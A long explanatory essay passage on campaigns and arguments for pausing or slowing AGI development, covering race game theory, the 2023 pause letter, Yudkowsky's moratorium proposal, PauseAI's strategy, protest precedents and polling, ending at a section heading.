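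The only method lc took from Israel was persuasion. lc proposed an organisation that would contact researchers at the leading developers, talk to them more than once, test which approaches worked, and help those who wanted to leave find other careers. lc had already tried persuasion on EleutherAI, a collective that released large language models openly, by arguing politely with several members in its online chat for about an hour. Some admitted that they should not have published a piece of capabilities research, and soon afterwards the group began using its models for alignment research.

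This is weak evidence, as lc partly recognised. EleutherAI had already hinted at the change in a blog post, and its members already believed that AGI was dangerous, unlike most researchers at DeepMind. The comparison with Iran also has problems, because Iran is a single country with a limited supply of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas an AI company can usually replace a researcher who leaves, and another company may hire that researcher. Israel also has an air force and an intelligence service, whereas lc was asking for volunteers. But the comparison is still useful for showing that delay can be very valuable to people who do not expect to prevent a technology permanently.

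### Losing the careful people and offending the rest

If a campaign persuades researchers to quit, the most worried will be the ones who leave. A commenter asked lc whether AGI would then just come from Meta, built by people who cared less. lc replied that a researcher's good intentions hardly matter if the research speeds up AGI, and that nobody would leave nuclear scientists in Iran's programme as a check on their more radical colleagues. Grace also doubted the case for staying to have influence, arguing that if nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI acceptable values, it makes very little difference how the person who switches it on feels.

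Both replies depend on careful builders doing barely better than careless ones. Someone who thinks Anthropic is half as likely as Meta to cause a catastrophe should not want Anthropic's staff to resign. The objection is much weaker against a law that binds every developer in a country than against a recruitment drive, because the law restrains careless developers as well as careful ones. It can still favour careless developers abroad.

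But a campaign for such a law might make enemies. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who expected regulation to fail because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Others called such a campaign "defecting" against friends in the industry.

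Grace answered that many machine learning researchers would presumably welcome some caution, since the median researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. She also rejected the word "defecting", because nobody has a moral right to endanger the world and so campaigners would not be violating one. The companies might retaliate, but she thought this should be weighed as a practical risk. If alignment researchers could not risk offending the companies, other people could do the campaigning.

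The last answer is the most useful, and it is roughly the division of labour that later emerged. It depends on the companies telling the two groups apart. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, pointed out that the value of the companies' goodwill also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is a century away, today's companies probably won't build it, but if it is ten or twenty years away, influence over them matters a great deal. Another reader warned that if safety advocates are close to the companies and relaxed about regulation that suits the companies, the public may conclude that talk of extinction is a scheme to keep out competitors.

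### Chips that pile up during a halt

During a halt to training, people can still make better chips and find more efficient algorithms. Suppose a fixed budget buys twice as much effective computing each year. After a three-year halt, a company could train a model with eight times as much computing as before. Without the halt, it would have trained models with two and four times as much first, and people could have seen how those models behaved. Critics call this accumulated potential an overhang. It might let one developer get far ahead of everyone else, or build a dangerous system before anyone had experience with a slightly weaker one.

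Grace found this plausible. But the argument applies mainly to a halt that lets computing power keep growing and then lifts all limits at once. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes reducing the supply of computing power, which would shrink the overhang. A regulator could also raise the permitted size of models in steps once a halt ended. Companies buy AI chips because they expect to use them, so a long halt would probably slow spending on chips. A six-month pause with a fixed end date would lack these protections, though it would also leave less time for an overhang to build up.

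A related argument is that people can delay AI by only a limited amount, and should save that delay until models are advanced enough for safety researchers to learn more from them. This is harder to answer, because a year of delay is probably more valuable at some stages than at others. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work needs enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, even if AI does most of the work. That supports saving some of the delay for late stages, but not necessarily all of it. Waiting also assumes that people will recognise the right moment and still have the power to stop, and the commenter who gave up on waiting had doubts about this.

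### Whether anyone can slow AI

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* says more bluntly that slowing AI through regulation "cannot possibly work". Grace thought even a year or two of delay would be worthwhile, because safety research would continue, governments that could not agree might change, and public opinion can shift very quickly, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020. Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted having little evidence.

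Grace did not worry much about regulators' ignorance, because slowing an industry takes far less understanding than running it well, and clumsy rules often cause delays unintentionally. This is probably true. However, a commenter on *We can prevent progress*, though certain that the US government could obstruct AI with red tape, had no confidence in its ability to spare safety research, which it might slow even more. A delay that slows both equally achieves much less than one that slows only AI development. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that it is hard to write a rule that bans AGI but allows safe machine learning when nobody knows how to make an AGI. Inspectors can identify nuclear work by its radioactive materials, but AI has no equally clear marker. Later proposals mostly use the amount of computing power instead.

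Grace's broader answer was that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. Some of the examples are striking:

- The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Early researchers in recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, stopped some of their experiments and then agreed guidelines at the Asilomar conference.
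- Very few people have pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, in any country, although no worldwide treaty forbids either and a country might gain from them. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him.
- Opposition slowed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering.

These cases are good evidence against the idea that people build whatever is profitable, but they may not resemble AI. No country fell behind a rival by going without a strep A vaccine, and one regulator could stop the trials in a large market. Genetic enhancement might make a country more competitive, but only once the children grew up, so no politician in office would see the benefit. An AI developer that kept going while others held back might gain within months. Nuclear power had obvious economic value from the start, and only some countries turned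 away from it, while France came to rely on it.

Nuclear weapons are closest to AI in military value. Grace considers non-proliferation an impressive case of coordination, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. But those nine include all the great powers. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, restraint by nearly everyone may only delay it.

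Asilomar is the best model for a pause, since researchers stopped until they had rules and then carried on. But they already had a fairly good idea of how to contain microbes, whereas nobody knows how long alignment will take. Violations would be easier to detect in AI than in embryo editing, because a data centre for frontier training is easier to find than a laboratory. The precedents suggest that a delay of some years is quite achievable. A worldwide ban lasting decades looks possible but has no close precedent.

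Grace also mentions penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year, yet nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Economic incentives are evidently sometimes too weak to get a valuable technology developed quickly. That may have applied to AGI in 2000, but it hardly applies now that companies invest many billions of dollars in the industry.

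### Whether it is a race

The most common objection to slowing AI was that China, or a less careful company, would win the race. Alexander asked readers of his essay to choose between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. He wrote that an agreement with China sounded really hard, but he conceded the point when AI policy people asked whether it was harder than solving alignment. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he complained that people were citing the essay as an authority against slowing AI, and wrote, "I'm not against it".

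Grace questioned whether the situation was a race. In a simple arms race, each of two sides has property worth 10 units and can spend 1 unit on weapons. A side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units, for a net gain of 9. If both build, each loses the 1 unit it spent. Building is better whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

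Now suppose that building destroys everything for certain. A side that builds loses 11, so it should not build even if the other side will. Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace also considers a 50% chance of destruction, with the ordinary arms race if the world survives. The expected payoffs to one side are then:

| | The other side waits | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −10 |
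| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, waiting if the other waits and building if the other builds. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. Between the two, the better choice depends on what each side expects the other to do, so talking to the other side can be more useful than trying to beat it. The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and the real cut-offs could be anywhere. Someone who values human survival at far more than ten times the cost of a research programme would stop building at a much lower risk.

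Grace also answered the objection by pointing out that if the United States would slow down but for China, then China can slow both countries simply by proposing it. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises a later essay in which Alexander argues that America would keep its lead under safety rules, because they add at most 1–2% to the cost of training and the US has about ten times China's computing power. This argument supports safety rules but not a halt, which would cost far more than 2%.

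### A race that looks worth running

Grace built a spreadsheet model to test the argument that if a rival with worse values will build AGI anyway, even a small chance of beating them is worth taking. In the model, two developers, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between capabilities and safety. More capability makes a developer more likely to finish first, while some of each developer's safety work also helps the other.

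In one of Grace's cases, the assumptions all seem to favour racing. An unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing extinction, and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Bob puts all his effort into capabilities. Alice has a 50% chance of finishing first if she does the same, and no chance if she puts all her effort into safety. Alice would handle AGI well, but Bob has a 5% chance of turning a good outcome into a slightly bad one. Only half of Alice's safety work carries over to Bob.

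The comparison is easy to work through if we count utopia as worth 1, extinction as 0, and a mediocre future as 0.05 if it is good or −0.05 if it is bad. We also assume that an unaligned AGI that causes neither extinction nor lock-in turns out as well as an aligned one.

If Alice races and wins, the expected value is 0.86 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 0.864. If Bob wins instead, his mistakes lower this to 0.818. Each wins half the time, so racing is worth about 0.841. If Alice works only on safety, Bob certainly wins, but his AGI now has a 50% chance of being aligned. The expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.948, if it is aligned and still 0.818 if it isn't, so working only on safety is worth about 0.883.

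| | Alice races | Alice works only on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice finishes first | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of extinction | 7% | 3.5% |
| Expected value | 0.841 | 0.883 |

Alice does better by losing. She gives up a 50% chance of winning, but she is only slightly better than Bob, so this subtracts about 0.023. Making Bob's AGI safer adds about 0.065.

The result depends heavily on two of the numbers. If less than about 18% of Alice's safety work reached Bob, she should race. She should also race if Bob's chance of spoiling the outcome were above about 13%, with everything else unchanged. This case will therefore not persuade someone who thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be nearly as bad as extinction, or someone who expects a rival to ignore published safety work. The case does show what Grace claimed, which was only that the right choice is not obvious and that people's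 intuitions about races are unreliable.

### When a state would prefer a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so they have an interest in the answer, but the model is explicit enough for anyone to check.

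The players are two states, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything, and if W is 0, losing is as good as winning. A state that races has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI, a figure the paper bases on surveys of researchers, and a state that pauses has no such risk. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm C, where C = 3 means the harm is three times as large as the benefit of a safe win.

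Racing also makes a state faster. How much this helps depends on σ, which stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. Let s be the chance that a racing state keeps control, here 0.85, let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when

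C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

If its rival races, it does at least as well by pausing when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

Take two equally strong states, so that P = 0.5, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The first condition gives C ≥ 1.59 and the second C ≥ 8.86. If C is 3, the payoffs to each state are:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
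|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

As in Grace's 50% game, each state should do what the other does. If both pause, neither gains by breaking the moratorium, but if they expect each other to race, they will race. The paper calls this situation Trust. Below 1.59 both states race, and above 8.86 both pause whatever the other does. The thresholds fall if winning matters less or the path to superintelligence is less certain:

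| Two equal states | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

A moratorium is harder to sustain when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3 as before. The leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and that is worth the risk to it. The moratorium therefore fails because of the weaker state, unless the leader offers it something, such as a share of the benefits.

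The threshold between equal states is as low as 1.59 because of several assumptions, most importantly that racing carries a 15% risk. If a government thought the risk was 1% and the speed advantage was the same, the threshold would rise to about 38. Governments that disagree about a moratorium may well agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about how likely it is.

The model also assumes that a pause removes the risk completely and that one of the paused states still ends up with superintelligence. These assumptions fit slow, safe development better than a lasting ban. If a pause left a 5% risk and racing gave the same speed advantage, the threshold would be about 2.7. Both states also put the same value on C, so the model doesn't cover negotiations between a government that fears losing control and one that does not.

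Roussel and colleagues list further simplifications: there are only two states, they choose only once, and each acts as a single rational player, whereas an American president also has to think about the next election. They expect that more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. The paper also leaves open how each state would know that the other had paused, which is the main subject of the later work on treaties.

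The paper's claim that governments are coming to see a higher C is less convincing than its model. The evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, and two events from 2023: the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A government also gives up very little by signing a declaration, whereas pausing in this model means giving up the chance to raise its odds of winning from even to better than four in five.

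## 2023: the pause letter and the first campaign groups

Until 2023, people argued about slowing AI down mostly on blogs and web forums. The general public first heard the argument through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Two months later, a software entrepreneur in Utrecht founded PauseAI to campaign in the streets for a pause.

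### A six-month pause

The institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would agree on safety rules, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, and liability for harm.

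More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had also advised on the text. Some of the early names were false. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter got out before its planned release and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed.

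Compliance with the demand would have been hard to verify. The institute suggested measuring a model's power by the computing used to train it, but OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI, the leading developer, could therefore have complied for a while without changing its plans, and outsiders could not have told a pause from the ordinary gap between two models.

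The length of the pause was also a problem. When people asked whether other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short for that. It also admitted that the rules and institutions it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Both answers are probably right, but they mean that a pause short enough to keep the leaders ahead would end before the work it was meant for was done.

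The institute believed that the companies would like a pause and kept going only because they were competing. That is possible, and it matches the games in which each side stops if it expects the other to stop. But a letter gives no company a reason to expect its rivals to stop.

### What happened in the six months

No AI company paused development after the letter. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun, because companies went on to release more capable models and Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) agreed that the organisers had failed to get a pause but argued that they might be succeeding in the longer term. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the companies, and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI.

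Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing a slowdown without being called Luddites. This may be an honest account of his own expectations, but the institute's FAQ in March described the "central hope" as the companies pausing to coordinate on how to proceed more safely.

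It is also uncertain how much the letter changed the debate. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. But the EU began working on that law before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed politicians even without the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, saw "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws, and no major company that had committed to disclosing its training data.

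The letter may also have done some harm. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their credibility with developers. Hoffman had a business to protect, but opponents of campaigning had predicted this loss of credibility in 2022. The loss doesn't seem to have been large, because two months later the heads of three leading developers signed a statement about extinction.

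### Yudkowsky asks for more

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME article on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he argued that nobody would survive a failure here, so the first attempt would have to work. He thought it could reasonably take thirty years or more to learn how to make it work, and he saw no plan that could be completed during a six-month pause.

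He therefore proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and set a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the ceiling over the years as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

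Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation. He also distinguished the lawful force that backs every law and treaty from violence by individuals. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum discussion of the article, pointed out that Israel had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the case is a poor guide to bombing a data centre in China or Russia.

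Another commenter thought the policy made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. However, a person at 20% could also support it, especially since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Suppose enforcement would halve the risk of extinction from AI and add five percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. It would then reduce extinction risk by almost fifty points for someone at 99%, ten for someone at 20%, and two for someone at 4%. To reject the policy, the person at 20% would have to believe that airstrikes would do less to stop AGI than this example assumes, or would be more likely to start a nuclear war. Both beliefs are reasonable when the target belongs to a nuclear power.

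The article was useful even to people who rejected airstrikes. One reader sent it to four friends outside the field. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but still favoured slowing down drastically because experts took the possibility seriously. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat possible extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, but Meta's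 leaders did not. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the earlier trouble with false names.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble that presented the statement as a way to "open up discussion" of risks that people found difficult to raise. The statement did that well, and afterwards nobody could plausibly dismiss the fear of extinction as something only outsiders believed.

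But the one-sentence statement made no demand, so people who wanted to ban AGI could sign it, and so could people who thought their own company should build AGI before a careless rival did. That is why the companies' leaders signed it, even though the companies had made no commitment in response to the pause letter's definite demand. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a demand again, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence in a new statement.

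### The objection about present harms

Some AI ethics researchers thought the pause letter drew attention to the wrong problems. Its first footnote cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the dangers of large language models. But Gebru objected that the letter was sensationalist and emphasised a science-fiction scenario over the harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination by biased algorithms. Others accused the signatories of advertising for the industry by exaggerating what its models could do.

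The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive, and that it had supported work on both, including the EU's AI law and limits on autonomous weapons. The letter also included questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the letter's central demand was to stop training future models, which would not have helped someone wrongly denied a loan by an existing system.

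The charge of exaggeration looks weaker now, because models have advanced a long way since GPT-4. The complaint about neglect is harder to settle, because it depends on whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other. The two sides have at least worked together. In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against AI's existing harms, and each supplied about half the marchers.

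### The case for dropping AGI as a goal

A different group of critics wants researchers to stop pursuing AGI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term is too vague and contested to guide a science. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word for different goals and think they agree.
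- Vague goals produce bad experiments, because almost any result can count as progress.
- Researchers treat a choice about values, such as which abilities matter, as purely technical.
- Money or luck selects a goal that has little scientific or social merit.
- Developers call a system "general" to put off deciding what it is for, which also makes it hard to test.
- The goal leaves out the people AI will affect, and experts from other fields.

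Their best example is an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That test differs from OpenAI's public definition, and it would include a narrow product that was very profitable but exclude a highly capable one that made no money.

They recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, and giving more people a say in choosing them. They acknowledge careful attempts to define AGI, but argue that a better definition wouldn't be enough, because the word now carries too much hype and because people value AGI as a goal largely for its promise to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals.

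This argument would help anti-AGI organisations if researchers acted on it, because computing power that now goes into ever more general models would go into many separate projects, and AGI would arrive later. But it also counts against those organisations, because a goal too vaguely defined to pursue is hard to prohibit. A ban can avoid this problem by limiting something measurable, such as computing power, without mentioning AGI. Companies would also probably not give up a goal that attracts so much investment just because it is badly defined.

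### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had worried about AI since reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he put his job as chief executive of a software firm on hold to organise people who felt the same. In its first month the group protested at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and in November it demonstrated outside the international AI summit at Bletchley Park.

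Its detailed proposal, PauseAI (2024), calls for a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve large training runs and the release of new models. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety. A model counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three conditions:

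- It has more than 10¹² parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- Its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
- Its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

The last condition is useful because better algorithms can reduce the computing a model needs. If they halve it each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, well under the limit. But capability is much harder to inspect than computing, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained it. The proposal also suggests requiring approval for training runs above a size such as a billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was larger than that, so the agency would have to review a great many harmless models.

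PauseAI's charter, PauseAI (2026), says the group is not anti-technology and is not asking for a permanent stop. The 2024 proposal adds that if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems, which makes the charter less reassuring to a developer. "Pause" is still an accurate word, but the pause has no guaranteed end.

The branches also differ over what should happen afterwards. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* warns that putting all AI development into one organisation would create a single point of failure, and says PauseAI does not propose this. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch proposes letting companies develop a superhuman AI once alignment is solved. The international agency would control the AI before release and could use it to enforce the treaty, and groups of countries could veto the release. This would still give the agency a great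 deal of power, and a government that fears domination by a foreign superintelligence might not find the agency much better.

### What the branches and members do

PauseAI is a federation. A few people in a city can start a local group if their national branch approves, and a group that can run sustained campaigns may become a chapter, with more support and more obligations. The international body offers small grants and coaching, according to PauseAI's *National Groups*, and expects branches to follow its strategy but adapt it to local conditions. National chapters are now becoming separate legal entities that raise their own money, and PauseAI US is fully independent.

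The British branch costs about £100,000 a year. In the year to spring 2026 it trained about 60 volunteers from around the world at a conference, helped organise a debate in Parliament, and drafted some of the speeches. It also published a letter, signed by 63 politicians, that criticised Google DeepMind for not giving the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The branch suggests the letter influenced this decision, and it may have, but the press had also reported the lapse, and Google has not credited the letter.

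Most members do much less than this. PauseAI invites people to spend five minutes sharing posts, an hour handing out flyers or writing letters, or five hours at a protest or a meeting with a politician. British local groups give a standard talk about AI risk, visit their members of Parliament, and arrange transport to protests. PauseAI US, which has been active in 20 cities, asks volunteer group leaders for 5 to 15 hours a week to recruit members, collect petition signatures and lobby officials (*Local Group Leader*). De Simone (2025) says in *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* that the goal is a global treaty and federal and state safeguards.

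### The case for a mass movement

PauseAI reasons that some politicians agree with it but cannot act without public support. Acting would use up their influence and offend a growing industry, and few constituents write to them about AI. PauseAI therefore leaves briefings and draft laws mainly to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI, and tries to build public support. Its protests are meant to show how many people care about the issue and how seriously they take it, so PauseAI keeps the protests lawful and moderate in tone.

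PauseAI lists five conditions for a pause: public demand, agreement among experts and leaders, enough political will in several major powers, a workable technical plan, and the ability to act quickly when an event suddenly changes what is possible. It thinks it can help with public demand, political will and acting quickly. Political will looks the weakest of these, because PauseAI's method relies on politicians who fear losing elections, and China's leaders do not face competitive elections.

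Tegmark, one of its supporters, told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control and is terrified that a Chinese company might build something that could overthrow it. If so, China may want a treaty even without a protest movement. It would still need to believe that America would keep the treaty, and American voters can influence that.

Critics also argue that ordinary members may be poor advocates, and that many clumsy letters might persuade nobody. PauseAI replies that specialists supply the arguments, while the letters show that voters will remember the issue. Critics also worry that a mass movement will become hostile to all AI, or violent. To prevent this, PauseAI keeps to the single demand in its name and refuses to work with groups it expects to encourage violence. A small organisation of committed people can easily keep to one demand, but nobody knows whether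 PauseAI still could if it gained a million members who were mainly angry about their jobs.

Some people who fear AI doubt that a pause would help. *Pause For Thought* reports a debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause meant, whether it was possible, or whether it would help. PauseAI accepts that a pause in one country could give a less cooperative country the lead, so it says the pause must be international. It also says that an organised public would be useful for any serious safety policy. That is a good reason to fund the movement even if a treaty is unlikely, but the movement must then be willing to support a weaker law when one is on offer.

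Growth is the most concrete part of PauseAI's case. The British organiser counts fewer than 50 people at the largest protest before the 2025 expansion and about 300 at the London march in February 2026, and estimates that attendance doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would reach the million the branch imagines in Westminster at the end of 2032, after almost twelve more doublings. Half of the 300 came through Pull the Plug, so the total overstates PauseAI's own following.

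The branch is counting on a sudden surge in support rather than steady growth. In its scenario, an AI catastrophe short of extinction frightens millions of people, and an existing organisation tells them where to march. This is plausible, since protest movements often grow suddenly. But success then depends on a disaster that alarms the public, happens early enough to matter, and leads people to demand a pause rather than a smaller remedy. PauseAI also has to stay solvent until then, and in 2026 it reported that its funding would last only until October.

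### Whether lawful protest works

The European campaign against genetically modified crops is an encouraging precedent. In the late 1990s, protesters faced large companies, a profitable technology and a hostile American government, and had little evidence that the food had harmed anyone. Supermarkets removed it from their shelves, and the European Union approved no new modified crops until 2004. So a movement can stop a technology over a harm that has not happened, even when most experts disagree.

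The comparison fails when only one region acts. Europe could refuse the crops while American farmers kept planting them, and Europeans were no less safe by their own standards. If superintelligence is as dangerous as PauseAI believes, a pause that only Europe observes protects nobody. Shoppers could also buy ordinary food instead at little cost, whereas a company that gives up a better model may lose its customers.

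Campaigners for many causes also cite the "3.5% rule", which comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on several hundred campaigns since 1900. No campaign in the original data failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people. But the research covered attempts to overthrow governments or win independence rather than change one policy, and Chenoweth later identified exceptions in Brunei and Bahrain. The pattern also does not show that high participation causes success, because a cause that attracts so many people may already be winning. Many campaigns succeeded with fewer people, so PauseAI need not treat 3.5% as a minimum.

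*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades, and residents of Indiana and Missouri blocked data centres. But success was often partial or reversible, and institutions responded by denying harm, delaying, or making small concessions. The researchers chose well-documented cases for variety, so the study does not give a general rate of success.

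Four conditions helped, and the students had all of them: a tangible harm with a clear culprit, a visible coalition, an authority able to enforce a change, and a cheap alternative for the institution. PauseAI can build a coalition, but the catastrophe it fears has no victims yet, and the companies have no cheap alternative to training better models. Pi and colleagues also advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a victory, because institutions can undo a concession while implementing it. This advice matters especially for a pause, because a government could end one in a day.

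### What the public wants

Most Americans polled would like AI to slow down, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Shortly after the letter came out, the polling company YouGov asked US adults about a six-month pause, and about 60% were in favour. In the same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, asked about 2,400 US adults using wording it considered more neutral, and 51% were in favour. Two advocacy groups later sponsored polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had YouGov ask about 1,000 voters whether they wanted AI development to go slower or faster. The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults about superhuman AI in 2025.

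| Poll | What people could support | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slowing AI down | 72% | 8% preferred speeding up |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% | 5% preferred fast development with little regulation |

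The two polls from April 2023 suggest that wording can move support for a pause by seven to ten percentage points, but supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even with the less favourable wording. The higher figures come from questions that are easier to agree with. Supporting "slower" development commits a person to much less than supporting a halt. The 64% in the last row overstates support for a permanent ban, because it also includes people who would accept superintelligence after a safety test.

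Campaign groups tend to quote the higher poll results. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* reports that almost 70% support a pause and over 60% support an international treaty to ban AGI. A commenter on *Is Pausing AI Possible* doubted that the public understands the alignment problem well. That is probably true, but voters can have a reasonable opinion about AGI without understanding the technical problem, just as they can about living next to a nuclear reactor.

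A more serious limitation is that none of the four questions asked people to give anything up. Someone can favour a pause in a survey and still vote for a candidate who promises cheaper medicine from faster AI. If Wiblin is right that most people don't yet consider the issue very important, politicians can safely ignore the majority until the issue starts to affect how people vote.

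## 2023 to 2026: research by groups that refuse to build

While PauseAI was organising its first protests, MIRI was turning into an anti-AGI organisation. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in January 2024 that MIRI would prioritise policy and public communication over alignment research. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. But MIRI kept a research staff, and other groups that train no frontier models were also doing research. Their findings are the best evidence on whether an organisation can study AGI without building it.

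### Why MIRI changed course

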